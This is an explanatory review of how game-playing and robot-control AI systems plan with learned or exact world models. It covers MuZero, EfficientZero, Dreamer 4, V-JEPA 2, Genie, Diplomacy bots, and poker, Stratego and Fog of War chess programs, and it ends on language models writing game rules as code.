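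This last result is relevant to value equivalence. When Anand and colleagues decoded MuZero's latent states in a maze game called Chaser, they could locate the player's character at the current step but not five steps later. When they added image reconstruction to the training, they could do both. In games with varied levels, rewards alone may be too weak a signal for learning even the parts of the dynamics that affect the score. However, the extra training changed the policy and value networks as well as the model, so the improvement cannot be attributed to more accurate dynamics alone. The benefit also depended on the variety of levels, and the extra training barely helped when there were only ten training levels.

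A better model helped less when the goal changed. In Metaworld, Anand and colleagues trained MuZero on 45 robot-arm tasks and then gave it new tasks with the same arm. Its success rate fell from 77% to 18%, and training it to reconstruct images barely changed the lower figure. The model-free learner reached 11%. Anand and colleagues suspect that the hard part was discovering what the new task rewarded. A simulator that returned only the arm's next position would not provide that information.

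### Where the bottleneck lies

The model's accuracy matters most when the search explores moves unlike those in training. Replacing MuZero's learned model with the true one improves its play only slightly on most tasks, as long as the policy prior keeps the search near moves from training and the value network evaluates the states reached after a few steps. Without the value network, or with a uniform prior, model errors can make the search useless.

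Replacing the learned model with the true one often exposes a fault elsewhere. In the unfamiliar mazes, the true simulator allowed searches 25 times longer before scores began to fall, but scores still fell because of errors in the value function and the policy prior. In Two-Room, the planner's search could not find the doorway even with exact dynamics. A more accurate model therefore may not fix a failing planner, and researchers who have a simulator can easily check by swapping it in.

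The evidence is weakest for tasks where search contributes most. Hamrick and colleagues' programs depended heavily on search during play in Go, but Go was the one task they left out of the swap. For full-size Go, the only evidence is the comparison of MuZero with AlphaZero, whose networks also differed. Further experiments of this kind can't overcome another limit, which is that researchers can substitute the true dynamics only if they have them. Every result here therefore comes from a game or a simulated body. For a robot handling real objects, researchers can compare the model's predictions with what happens, but they can't run the same search in a perfect copy of the world to measure how much the model's errors reduce performance.

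## How much experience a learned model needs

Every learned model in those experiments, including MuZero's, was trained on data from a simulator. MuZero's model replaces the rules only inside the search. Where no simulator exists, the experience has to come from real trials or recordings, which are slower and more expensive to collect. The amount of experience a planner needs therefore limits where people can use it.

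### Unlimited simulated play

Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero learned chess from 44 million games of self-play and shogi from 24 million. For Go, their 2017 preprint gives 21 million games, but the version published in *Science* a year later gives 140 million. Yamashita (2019) asked on a computer-Go mailing list whether the higher figure was a misprint. It probably was not, because the stated training time also rose, from 34 hours to 13 days, and Google DeepMind (2018) also gives 13 days.

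*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) estimates that a professional plays about five games a day. At that rate, 21 million games would take 11,500 years and 140 million about 77,000.

Schrittwieser and colleagues do not report how many board games MuZero played, but their settings allow a rough estimate. MuZero trained on about two billion positions over a million steps. They report that the standard program drew about one training sample for every ten positions it played. If that ratio held for Go, MuZero produced some 20 billion positions, or over 100 million games of 150 moves. AlphaZero's published numbers imply a similar ratio. Taking the rules out of the search does not seem to have reduced the number of games much, if at all.

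The stated total for Atari is 20 billion frames per game. At 60 frames a second, that is more than ten years of continuous play for one game and about 600 years for all 57.

Two programs from 2019 used even more experience and did no search during play, relying on a policy network to choose each action directly. DeepMind's AlphaStar played the strategy game StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a battle game between teams of five. AlphaStar first learned to imitate human games, and then each of its agents played for the equivalent of up to 200 years, according to DeepMind. A later version ranked above 99.8% of active human players. OpenAI Five played for the equivalent of 45,000 years over ten months, according to OpenAI, and then beat the reigning world champions, although the match allowed only 17 of the game's more than 100 heroes.

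| Program | Experience in training | Search during play |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million games | yes |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million or 140 million games | yes |
| MuZero, each Atari game | 20 billion frames (over 10 years) | yes |
| AlphaStar, each agent | up to 200 years | no |
| OpenAI Five | 45,000 years | no |

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five did not use a simulator to look ahead, but they needed one to learn. Their developers ran many copies of the real game at once, faster than a person could play it. A program that does not search can therefore still depend on a fast, exact simulator for its training experience.

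*Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024) supports the same point with a different method. Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind took ten million games people had played online and used Stockfish to score every legal move in their positions, about 15 billion moves in all. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict the scores. During play, the network rates each legal move once, and the program plays the one with the best rating. The program reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against humans on the site Lichess, which is grandmaster level.

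Stockfish produced the scores by searching with exact rules for 50 milliseconds per move, which took the equivalent of 24 years on a single processor. The network stores a compressed version of the results and is still weaker than Stockfish. It receives only the current board as input, so it cannot detect when a move would repeat an earlier position and allow a draw, and Ruoss and colleagues had to add a check for this.

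### A deployed use with an exact simulator

Some tasks outside games also provide unlimited exact experience, because the system being controlled is a program. Video compression is one example. Google DeepMind's *AlphaZero and MuZero* calls it MuZero's main practical use and says MuZero reduces the data needed to deliver YouTube videos.

Mandhane and colleagues described the method in 2022, in *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*. VP9 is a video format that YouTube uses. For each frame, the encoder needs a number that sets how coarsely to compress it. A coarse setting saves bits but loses detail. Later frames often copy parts of earlier ones, so a bad choice can affect the rest of the clip. MuZero picks these numbers in order, to get the best picture within a limit on the total size.

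The encoder itself was the simulator. In training, MuZero chose the settings, the encoder compressed the clip, and the researchers measured the size and quality of the result. MuZero received a reward of +1 if it had done better than its own recent average on that clip and −1 if it had done worse, so each clip ended in a win or a loss, as in a board game. At equal quality, its videos were about 6% smaller on average than those made with the encoder's usual settings. On live YouTube traffic, the reduction was about 4%.

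An encoder is accurate but too slow to run hundreds of times per frame, so a learned model was useful inside the search. This situation resembles that of the exact but slow physics simulators. It does not test the harder case, where nobody has an accurate simulator to learn from.

### Two hours of play

Schrittwieser and colleagues also built MuZero Reanalyze, a version for smaller budgets. It searches previously played positions again with its latest network, which can produce better policy targets than the original search did. It also draws an average of two training samples from each position, instead of 0.1. With 200 million frames per game, a hundredth of the original budget, its median score was 731% of the human tester's. MuZero had reached 2,041% with the full budget, and the best model-free program reached 431% with the smaller one.

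Two hundred million frames is still over five weeks of continuous play. The Atari 100k benchmark allows only 100,000 actions per game, each lasting four frames, which gives an agent about two hours of play. The human testers whose scores count as 100% practised for roughly as long. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) explains that the benchmark's 26 games do not need advanced exploration or memory. The benchmark therefore excludes *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which MuZero scored zero.

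When Ye and colleagues trained MuZero under these conditions, its mean score was 56% and its median 23%. SPR, a model-free program, did better, with a mean of 70% and a median of 42%. Learning a model seemed to be a disadvantage when data was scarce. Ye and colleagues then made three changes to MuZero and called the result EfficientZero.

The first change gives the dynamics function a direct target. MuZero relies on an indirect signal, which is weak when rewards are rare and the value estimates are still poor. EfficientZero also runs the representation function on the next real screen and trains the dynamics function to predict the resulting latent state, so a single observed step supplies a target of at least several hundred numbers. Training on this comparison adjusts only the prediction. If it could also adjust the target, the network might make every latent state identical, and the predictions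 would match perfectly but carry no information.

EfficientZero also predicts the running total of rewards along a path, rather than exactly when each reward will arrive. The timing can be hard to predict. In *Pong*, a player who does not move will clearly miss the ball, but it is hard to name the frame in which the point will be lost. The search adds up the rewards along a path anyway, so EfficientZero predicts their sum directly, using a network that takes the predicted latent states in order as input. When Ye and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same *Pong* data, predicting each reward separately fitted the training data better but did worse on new data, a sign of overfitting.

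The last modification changes how EfficientZero learns from old games. With little data, the program has to reuse games it played when it was much weaker, so the recorded rewards in MuZero's value targets reflect mistakes it would no longer make. EfficientZero uses fewer recorded rewards the older the game is, then runs a new search from the point where they stop to estimate the rest. In tests on the game *Up N Down*, this reduced the average error of the targets from 0.657 to 0.569, but it also makes the targets depend more on the learned model.

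Ye and colleagues removed each change in turn to measure its effect:

| Program, after two hours of play | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 56% | 23% |
| EfficientZero | 194% | 109% |
| without the target for latent states | 88% | 34% |
| without the predicted reward totals | 148% | 55% |
| without the correction for old games | 148% | 84% |

The target for latent states mattered most. Ye and colleagues trained a decoder to turn predicted latent states back into images, and it produced recognisable screens for EfficientZero but failed for the version without this target. A program with two hours of experience has seen too few rewards to learn what a value-equivalent model can ignore, and it learns faster by predicting more than it needs. Anand and colleagues found the same in games with varied levels. With plentiful data, the target for latent states still sped up training,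 but the correction for old games was no longer necessary.

EfficientZero's scores varied widely from game to game. It beat the human tester in 14 of the 26 games, scoring about 1,430% of the human level in *Breakout* but only 0.1% in *Private Eye*. Without *Breakout*, its mean score would fall from 194% to about 145%. It also remained far below what unlimited play can achieve. In *Ms. Pacman* it scored 1,281 points, compared with 243,401 for the original MuZero.

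The same changes helped on three simple tasks with simulated bodies, again with 100,000 steps each. On one task, which required using camera images to swing up a pole on a cart, EfficientZero scored 813 and MuZero scored 219. A model-free program that received the exact positions and speeds scored 835. But EfficientZero could choose among only five settings for each control, and this approach would not be practical for a body with dozens of joints.

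### The best results on the two-hour budget

EfficientZero V2 extended the method to continuous actions by sampling them, much as Sampled MuZero does. Wang (2024) reports that it beat DreamerV3, a leading program that trains its policy inside a learned model, on 50 of 66 tasks with limited data. EfficientZero V2's mean score on Atari 100k was about 243% and its median about 129%.

That still appears to be the record. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) named EfficientZero V2 as the best program on the benchmark and listed mean scores of 96% to 146% for six recent programs that learn a world model but do not search in it. *NASDAQ* (2026) reported a mean score of 93% for a newer method, compared with 125% for DreamerV3.

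Search is not the only way to do well with little data, though. BBF, a model-free program from 2023, also passed the human level on Atari 100k, using a larger network, frequent retraining on the same data and periodic resets of part of the network. Feigenbaum and colleagues improved it in November 2026 by training five copies and averaging their value estimates. They report the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarter of the scores so that a few easy games like *Breakout* cannot dominate. On this measure, BBF scored 0.84 and the five copies 0.96, where 1 is the human level. (BBF does better when it trains more on each step, which the researchers could not afford.)

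BBF and EfficientZero each train a network to predict its own later latent states, but only EfficientZero searches. Much of the saving in data probably comes from learning to predict, which fits what Anand and colleagues and Hessel and colleagues found with larger budgets.

Both routes replace experience with computation. The five copies took about eight times as much computing time as one BBF. Making a single network five times larger took 14 times as much and lowered the score to 0.72. When trials wear out a robot or may harm a patient, needing fewer of them can justify an eightfold increase in computing time.

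### Go and chess on a small budget

No published program seems to have reached superhuman strength at full-size Go or chess with anything close to two hours of experience, or a hundred thousand moves, which is about 670 games of Go. KataGo, one of the most efficient strong Go programs, played about 4.2 million games in its main training run, roughly 6,000 times as many, and it searched with exact rules throughout. Even on the small 9×9 board, Wu and colleagues trained each of their AlphaZero and MuZero programs on 600,000 games.

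One reason is that few researchers have tried. A developer who wants a stronger Go program can easily generate more games. Atari researchers train on little gameplay because they are interested in tasks where generating more experience is impossible.

Saving data is also harder in Go. Most of the 26 Atari games award points every few seconds, whereas a game of Go gives a single result after 150 moves or more, so 670 games would give a program only 670 results. The program could get more out of each game by searching longer, but with a learned model those searches would rely on rules inferred from the same 670 games. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that longer searches improve play much more in Go than in Atari. Errors in the model therefore have more opportunity to do harm in Go.

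A program that has the exact rules has an advantage, because it can search for any length of time without playing another game. It can also start from records of human games, as Eric Jang recommends. These records reduce the amount of self-play but do not make the total experience small, since people had to play those games first.

### Learning from recordings

An untrained program can't safely drive a car or operate a machine, so it may have to learn without any interaction, using only recordings of what others did. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) argues that a learned model is especially useful here because the world responds to actions in the same way when the task changes. One model can then serve many tasks. This applies less to MuZero, whose model learns only what matters for one set of rewards.

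Dreamer 4, from 2025, learned to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play, without playing the game itself during training. OpenAI had paid the people who made the recordings for an earlier project. A player who starts with nothing has to collect wood, make a series of tools, and find and smelt iron before mining a diamond, which takes over 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

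The program learned in three stages. First, a large network, the world model, learned to predict the next frames of the recordings from the previous frames and the player's actions. The program then learned to imitate the players' actions and to predict when they would complete each step towards a diamond. In the last stage, it practised inside the world model by reinforcement learning. It started from moments in the recordings, let the model generate what happened next, and adjusted its policy to complete more steps. It did not search during play.

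*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* reports that its agent found a diamond in 0.7% of 1,000 hour-long Minecraft test games and made an iron pickaxe, the tool needed to mine one, in 29%. It did much better than VPT, OpenAI's earlier program, with a hundredth of the data. It also beat programs that used a general vision and language model to imitate human players. The success rate for diamonds is low, but no program had previously obtained one by learning only from recordings of human play.

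Dreamer 4 could learn such a long task from a model that retains only about ten seconds of the past because its practice runs started from recorded moments. The runs could be short, which limited compounding error, so the model did not have to stay accurate for an hour. The value function carried information about success from later moments back to earlier ones. But this works only if the recordings include the late stages of the task. Dreamer 4's recordings showed people finding diamonds many times, so the program did not have to discover how.

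Meta's V-JEPA 2, also from 2025, plans with a model learned from recordings. Assran and colleagues first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video to predict the latent states of hidden parts of each clip. The videos don't record actions as commands, so the network could not yet predict what a given movement of a robot arm would do. To predict this, the researchers added a second network, trained on less than 62 hours of recordings of human-controlled robot arms, including failed attempts.

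The planner receives a picture of the goal and, like those that Jia and colleagues studied, uses the cross-entropy method to find movements that the model predicts will lead close to it. After one movement it takes a new picture and plans again. Assran and colleagues tested it on robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data:

| Task | Cup | Box |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp the object | 65% | 25% |
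| Move the object while holding it | 75% | 75% |
| Pick the object up and place it elsewhere | 80% | 65% |

The arm also reached a given point without an object every time. Unlike most of the learned planners discussed so far, this one was tested on real objects, and the robots had no practice in the new rooms. But the tasks last only seconds. For picking up and placing, the researchers also supplied pictures of two intermediate stages, so the planner did not have to work out the sequence. They tried several camera positions before finding one that worked well, and each movement took about 16 seconds to plan.

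The 62 hours also understate the network's total experience, because it had already learned from over a century of video how objects tend to move. That video was easy to obtain because people had recorded it for other purposes. No comparable supply of recordings exists for a factory machine or a chemical process.

### Generated worlds as a source of experience

If a learned model were general and accurate enough, it could supply experience for tasks nobody had recorded. Google DeepMind's Genie models are an attempt at this. A user describes a scene in words or supplies an image, and the model generates a video that responds to the user's actions.

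The main limit is how long a scene holds together. Genie 4, released in October 2026, supports "around a minute of continuous interaction", according to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*. 虎嗅网's *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that The Verge put the limit at two minutes, twice that of the public version of Genie 3. The two figures may refer to different things, such as the usual and maximum lengths. Progress since Genie 3 is hard to measure because NeurIPS's *Genie 3*, a conference talk summary, already described it as consistent for minutes.

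Within that time, objects and details can still change, and Google DeepMind warns that this gets worse as a scene runs on or the user moves around. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of a castle that has gained a tower when the visitor returns. This may not matter to a film-maker, but a robot learning to fetch an object from another room needs it to stay where it was.

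Google DeepMind has used Genie 3 to test SIMA, its program for following instructions in virtual worlds. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent*, the generated world responds only to SIMA's actions and has no information about SIMA's goal. DeepMind lists training such programs as a future application of Genie 4. It also shows an early experiment in which a language model writes a plan for a robot and Genie 4 generates a video of the robot carrying it out. DeepMind gives no success rate for either, so they do not show that a skill learned in such a world works outside it.

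Better measurements exist for a narrower use, comparing policies that are already trained. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), DeepMind researchers used a video model adapted to one type of two-armed robot to predict how well eight versions of a robot's policy would do on five tasks. They checked the predictions against more than 1,600 real trials and found that the predictions separated the better versions from the worse ones. Ranking finished policies requires less accuracy than training new ones, because training reinforces any behavior that the model wrongly predicts will succeed.

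Speed is another obstacle to planning with these models. If a model generates video no faster than real time, a single copy would take over 13 minutes to compare 800 one-second continuations. V-JEPA 2 avoids much of this computation by predicting latent states without generating images.

### Where data needs have fallen most

The amount of experience needed has fallen most in short video games with frequent rewards. After two hours of play, EfficientZero's average scores are close to those that DQN, DeepMind's first successful Atari program, reached after 200 million frames. That is a 500-fold reduction in about six years. EfficientZero uses 50,000 times less experience than the original MuZero, but its scores are much lower in many games. Two hours is short enough to train on real equipment, provided that mistakes do little damage and someone can reset the task.

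KataGo trained on 4.2 million games of Go, about 33 times fewer than AlphaZero's 140 million, but its search still used the exact rules. Nobody has shown that a learned model can support superhuman Go play without millions of games.

For robots and long tasks such as mining diamonds in Minecraft, some programs now learn without any practice of their own in the real environment. People supplied the experience instead, by playing the game for 2,500 hours, steering robot arms or filming everyday life. These methods work best where such recordings are plentiful and already show something close to the desired behaviour. None of them can yet handle a task that requires long, precise lookahead, as Go does, but has as little data as robotics.

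## Chance, hidden information and other players

A planner with the exact rules of a game must still predict what those rules leave open. The rules of backgammon give the odds of each dice roll but not its result, and the rules of poker do not reveal the opponent's cards. In any game with other players, the rules limit their moves but do not determine which ones they will choose. Chess and Go have no dice or hidden pieces, and a result from game theory lets a program search them without information about its opponent's habits.

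### Planning for the best reply

Schmid illustrates the idea with a choice between two chess moves. The first wins a pawn whatever the opponent does. The second wins a rook against almost every reply but loses a queen against one. A planner that assumes the opponent will find the best reply takes the pawn, following the maximin rule of picking the move with the best worst case.

In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows the rule perfectly and plays both sides equally often is guaranteed not to lose on average to anyone. AlphaZero therefore has no separate model of its opponent, and its search uses the same network and formula to choose moves for both sides. The guarantee covers only perfect play, which is why an adversary could still beat KataGo.

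The rule also misses gains against weak opponents. If a pawn is worth 1, a rook 5 and a queen 9, and the opponent finds the damaging reply with probability *p*, the risky move gains 5(1 − p) − 9p on average, which is more than a pawn when *p* is below about 29%. To make those gains, a program would need to estimate *p*, which can't be derived from the rules of chess.

With three or more players the guarantee no longer holds, because two of them can gain at the expense of a third. A planner could assume that everyone else will team up against it, but then it would never form an alliance. Schmid adds that equilibrium policies, in which no player can gain by being the only one to change policy, are harder to compute for several players.

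Shared interests cause trouble even with two players. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right. Programs that learn by self-play might settle on the left and never crash into each other, then crash into people who keep right. More self-play would not expose the problem. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) write in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that programs that invented their own language would almost certainly not arrive at English. They note that self-play has still worked in six-player poker, which is highly adversarial and so gives players little reason to cooperate.

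### Predicting people in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. One player's unit can support another's attack, and winning almost always takes some cooperation. The rules determine the result of any set of orders, so a program can simulate a turn exactly if it knows what everyone has ordered.

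Researchers at Meta had built DORA, which learned Diplomacy from self-play and searched one turn ahead. It was superhuman in a two-player version of the game but played the full game poorly unless the other players were copies of itself. Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that the search needed a model of how people play.

They began with a network trained to imitate recorded human games. Imitation alone tends to produce weaker play than that of the people imitated, so a network of this kind also predicts too many blunders. Their search corrects it by assuming that people lean towards moves that are good for them. It predicts that a player will choose action *a* with a probability proportional to

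τ(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ),

where τ(a) is the imitation network's probability, Q(a) is the action's expected score, and λ sets how closely the prediction follows the network. Suppose the network gives an attack 20% and a supporting move 80%, and the attack is worth 0.30 against 0.25. With λ at 0.1, the predicted chance of an attack rises to 29%. With λ at 0.01, it rises to 97%. Each player's expected scores depend on what the others do, so the program repeats the calculation for all seven until the predictions settle. It draws λ from a range of values to represent different kinds of player, and uses a very small λ to choose its own move.

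Bakhtin and colleagues tested this program, Diplodocus, in a tournament without conversation between players. The tournament had 200 games, each with one program and six people, and each program played 50 of them. An equal share of the score among seven players would be 14.3%.

| Program | Other players during training | Average score | Rank among 43 regular participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | human-like, corrected by search | 27% | 1 |
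| Diplodocus-Low | the same, with a looser tie to human play | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | imitations of people | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | copies of itself | 13% | 32 |

The margins of error, about four points, are too wide to separate Diplodocus from BRBot or the best human players. The gap to DORA is much larger. DORA also searched using the same exact rules, so its weakness came from its predictions of how the other players would act.

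Cicero, Meta's next program, played the full game, in which players negotiate in private before each turn. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how its imitation network was trained to use the conversation as well as the board. In one example, Cicero plays France and offers England a truce. If England accepts, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that the English fleet will withdraw, and pulls back its own. If the reply is hostile, it predicts about a 90% chance of an attack and keeps its defences in place. A language model then writes messages that fit the chosen plan.

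Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who did not know that one of the players was a program. Its average score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top tenth of those who played more than one game. The five-minute turns may have helped hide its occasional contradictory messages.

The researchers had records of 125,261 human games, about 40,000 of which included conversations. An exact simulator can generate any number of games between programs, but those games add no evidence of how people behave.

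### Random outcomes

Chance is easier to handle when the exact rules are available, because they usually include the odds. A program can give the search tree a branch for each dice roll and weight the results by their probabilities. These extra branches make the tree larger. Backgammon has about 20 legal moves per turn and 21 distinct rolls of two dice, so the tree has about 420 branches per turn.

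MuZero cannot represent different chance outcomes separately, because its dynamics function returns a single next state for each action. Suppose a player rolls a die and then picks one of two moves. The first wins after an even roll and the second after an odd one. The player sees the roll before choosing, so the position before the roll is a certain win. The model has to use the same next state for even and odd rolls. If it learned from random play, it would predict that each move wins half the time and value the position as an even chance of winning. If it learned from perfect play, in which the chosen move always wins, it would predict that either move wins after any roll.

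Stochastic MuZero divides each step in two. In the blog post *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser (2022) explains that the first half leads from the state and action to an "afterstate". In backgammon, this is the board after a player has moved but before the opponent rolls. The second half leads from the afterstate to the next state and depends on a chance outcome. The search tree alternates between states and afterstates. At a state, the search uses MuZero's usual score to pick an action, and at an afterstate, it draws an outcome at random from the predicted probabilities.

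The program also has to discover what the chance outcomes are. During training, an encoder network assigns the observation that followed one of a fixed set of codes. A second network learns to predict the probability of each code from the afterstate alone. Of the two, the search uses only the second, since the next observation does not exist yet. After training on backgammon, the model gave weight to 21 outcomes, one for each distinct roll. In Go it used a single outcome, and the program played as well as the original MuZero.

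In the puzzle 2048, the player slides numbered tiles together, and a new tile appears at random after each move. The best earlier programs relied on an exact simulator, and Schrittwieser reports that Stochastic MuZero outperformed them with a learned model. It also did much better than the original MuZero. *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022), however, describes Stochastic MuZero's average of about 510,000 points as comparable to other learning programs. A news article on the research by He (2022) describes the program's results as similar to AlphaZero's or better.

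In backgammon, Stochastic MuZero beat the strongest setting of GNUbg, an open-source program that searches with the exact rules and dice odds. GNUbg examined several million positions per move, and Stochastic MuZero far fewer. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the learned model, because the two programs also evaluate positions differently. Both games have a short list of random events with fixed odds, which Stochastic MuZero could observe in as many simulated games as it needed. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) describes a later version of Stochastic MuZero that adds Gumbel MuZero's way of choosing moves to make training more efficient.

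A planner can treat another player's moves as chance outcomes too. Ozair, Li and colleagues did this with chess in *Vector Quantized Models for Planning* (2021). Their model learned a set of codes for the ways the environment might respond to a move, including the opponent's reply. The search then planned over its own moves and these codes. It did much better than a version of MuZero that also learned from a fixed set of games and treated the opponent as part of the environment.

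A planner that treats the opponent as chance gives up the maximin guarantee. In Schmid's example, if only 5% of the recorded opponents found the reply that wins the queen, the planner would go for the rook. That is the better choice against similar opponents, but it is a blunder against a stronger one. The method suits settings where the planner has records of the other players but no reason to think they will play the best reply.

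### Why a position's value depends on beliefs

Schrittwieser suggests that hidden cards can also look random to a player, so the same design could cover them. This works for patience played with a shuffled deck. Against an opponent, the odds depend on how both sides play. A raise in poker makes a strong hand more likely, but by how much depends on how often that opponent bluffs.

Suppose the pot holds two chips, and the first player is equally likely to have a winning or a losing hand. The first player can bet two more chips or give up the pot, and the second can call the bet or fold. The first player always bets a winning hand, and bets a losing one a fraction *b* of the time. A call wins four chips against a bluff and loses two against a winning hand, so calling gains chips on average when 4*b* is greater than 2, which means *b* is above one half.

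If the first player seldom bluffs, the second should fold, and a winning hand earns the two chips in the pot. If the first player often bluffs, the second should call, and the same hand earns four. The hand's value therefore depends on what the first player would have done with a different hand. AlphaZero's value function gives each position a single number and cannot represent this. A good player must also bluff at random, since an opponent could exploit any predictable pattern.

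When information is hidden, a search has to track the possible states and how likely each one is, and value them taking into account what both players believe. This gets harder as the number of possible states grows. In two-player Texas hold'em, each player has one of 1,326 possible hands, which makes about 1.6 million combinations for the two players, few enough for a computer to hold in memory.

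Fog of War chess is harder. Players see only the squares their pieces can move to. In *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2025) calculate that a player's observations are usually consistent with a million positions or fewer, but can be consistent with a billion. To predict the opponent, the program must also consider positions that the opponent thinks possible, then positions that the opponent thinks the program has not ruled out, and so on. The full set can reach 10¹⁸ positions. Stratego, a war game in which each side arranges 40 pieces in secret, has over 10³³ possible arrangements.

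### Poker, Stratego and Fog of War chess

Programs for these games have all used exact rules, but they differ in how they deal with what the rules leave hidden.

| Program and game | Exact | Learned | Record against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack, two-player poker (2017) | rules; list of possible hands | value of each hand, given both players' likely hands | first to beat professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em |
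| DeepNash, Stratego (2022) | rules, in training only | policy and value function; no search | 42 wins in 50 online games; 19–9 at the 2023 world championship |
| Ataraxos, Stratego (2025) | rules, in training and search | policy, value function and model of the hidden pieces | 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss against a four-time world champion |
| Obscuro, Fog of War chess (2025) | rules; list of possible positions | position values, taken from Stockfish | 16–4 against the top-ranked player |

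DeepStack keeps a probability for every hand that each player might hold. At each decision it solves the next part of the game afresh, and a neural network estimates the values beyond that point. The network's input includes both players' probabilities, so the same hand can have different values when those probabilities differ. This is practical with 1,326 hands, but the computation required grows with the number of hidden possibilities.

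DeepMind's (2022) Stratego program, DeepNash, does not use search. It learned a policy from self-play with a method designed to approach an equilibrium, and it picks moves from that policy without modelling the opponent's hidden pieces. DeepMind reported that DeepNash reached the all-time top three on Gravon, an online Stratego site. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that most strong players had left Gravon by then. They built the rival program Ataraxos, so they had an interest in the comparison, but DeepNash also lost to most of the top players it met at the 2023 world championship.

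Ataraxos restores search by learning to guess the hidden pieces. Sokota and colleagues first trained a policy and value network through 163 million games of self-play. They then trained a "belief network" on games between copies of the finished program, with the true pieces as targets. Before each move, the belief network samples possible arrangements of the hidden pieces. For each candidate move, the program simulates up to 40 further moves under these arrangements, using its own policy for both sides, and averages the values of the positions it reaches. It then shifts its policy a limited distance towards the moves that did best.

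Pim Niemeijer, the champion in the table, had three weeks to look for weaknesses in Ataraxos, which he knew would not adapt. The program also won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship. Training it cost under $8,000, while Sokota and colleagues estimate that training DeepNash cost $3 million to $4.5 million.

They also measured how much each part of the search contributed:

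| Version of Ataraxos | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| No search | 2,095 |
| Search, with hidden pieces guessed as if the opponent moved at random | 2,148 |
| Search, with the learned belief network | 2,218 |
| The same, but free to move any distance from the network's policy | 1,733 |

Search with exact rules and a crude guess at the hidden pieces added about 50 points, and the learned guess added another 70, although each figure could be off by about 40. In the last row, search without the limit made the program 362 points weaker than no search. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search overfitted to quirks of the policy it used to predict the opponent, which real opponents did not share. Even with an exact simulator, the search picked moves that looked good only because of errors in a prediction, much as planners do with a faulty learned model.

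In Barrage Stratego, a smaller version of the game, the policy network alone beat Niemeijer by 26 wins to 21 over 50 games. With search added, it won a second series by 31 to 14, even though Niemeijer had already played 50 games against a very similar opponent.

Sokota and colleagues applied the same design to Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. In two-player games, the program averaged 24.65 points out of 25. Its partner was a copy of itself, so the score does not measure how well it would cooperate with people. Bakhtin and colleagues cite earlier studies in which Hanabi programs trained by self-play did poorly with human partners.

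Obscuro, Zhang and Sandholm's Fog of War program, relies much more on the rules. It uses them to update a complete list of the positions consistent with what it has seen. On each move it samples a few hundred of these positions and builds a game tree from them, then alternates between computing an approximate equilibrium and extending the tree. To keep the tree small, it drops positions that matter only through long chains of reasoning about what each player knows. This can remove relevant positions, but it seems to work in practice.

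Obscuro has no learned model of its opponent and samples the possible positions uniformly. Its one learned part is the evaluation function of the chess engine Stockfish, which rates each position as if both players could see the whole board. When Zhang and Sandholm replaced that function with a simple formula based on material and visible squares, the full program scored 82% against the weakened one. The weakened program still narrowly beat the previous best program. Obscuro runs on an ordinary computer, but its approach needs a game with few enough possible positions to list and a good existing evaluation function, both of which Stratego lacks.

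Search may not be necessary even in games with hidden information. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) used self-play to train a policy network for an online strategy game, which took four graphics processors a week. The network beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Like the StarCraft and Dota programs, it trained on games generated with the exact rules. Its simulator ran at over 40 million frames a second.

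Sokota and colleagues expect their methods to work for many problems with hidden information if someone can build a fast and accurate simulator. They mention financial markets, military conflict and negotiation as settings where information is hidden. A simulator of a negotiation would have to model the people in it, and in Diplomacy, predicting people required a model trained on records of human games.

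## Game rules written as programs by language models

The programs for poker, Stratego and Fog of War chess all relied on rules that people had coded by hand. Language models can now write this code from a description of the game, and the result is called a code world model. It is an ordinary program, so it runs quickly and may be an exact simulator of the game. But like a learned model, it may contain mistakes, and a planner that searches with it will act on them.

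### From a description to a program

In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) give a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a written description of a game and records of five games between players who move at random. The model uses these to write a Python program whose functions list the legal moves, apply a move, give each player's view and reward, and detect the end of the game. If the game has dice or cards, another function gives the probability of each outcome.

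The first version of the program often has mistakes, so the system turns every recorded move into unit tests, which are small automatic checks. The program must reproduce the recorded next state, rewards and legal moves without crashing. When a test fails, the language model receives the error message and rewrites the program. This continues until all the tests pass or the model reaches its limit of about 500 calls. The system keeps a tree of earlier versions, so it can abandon a bad rewrite and repair a different version.

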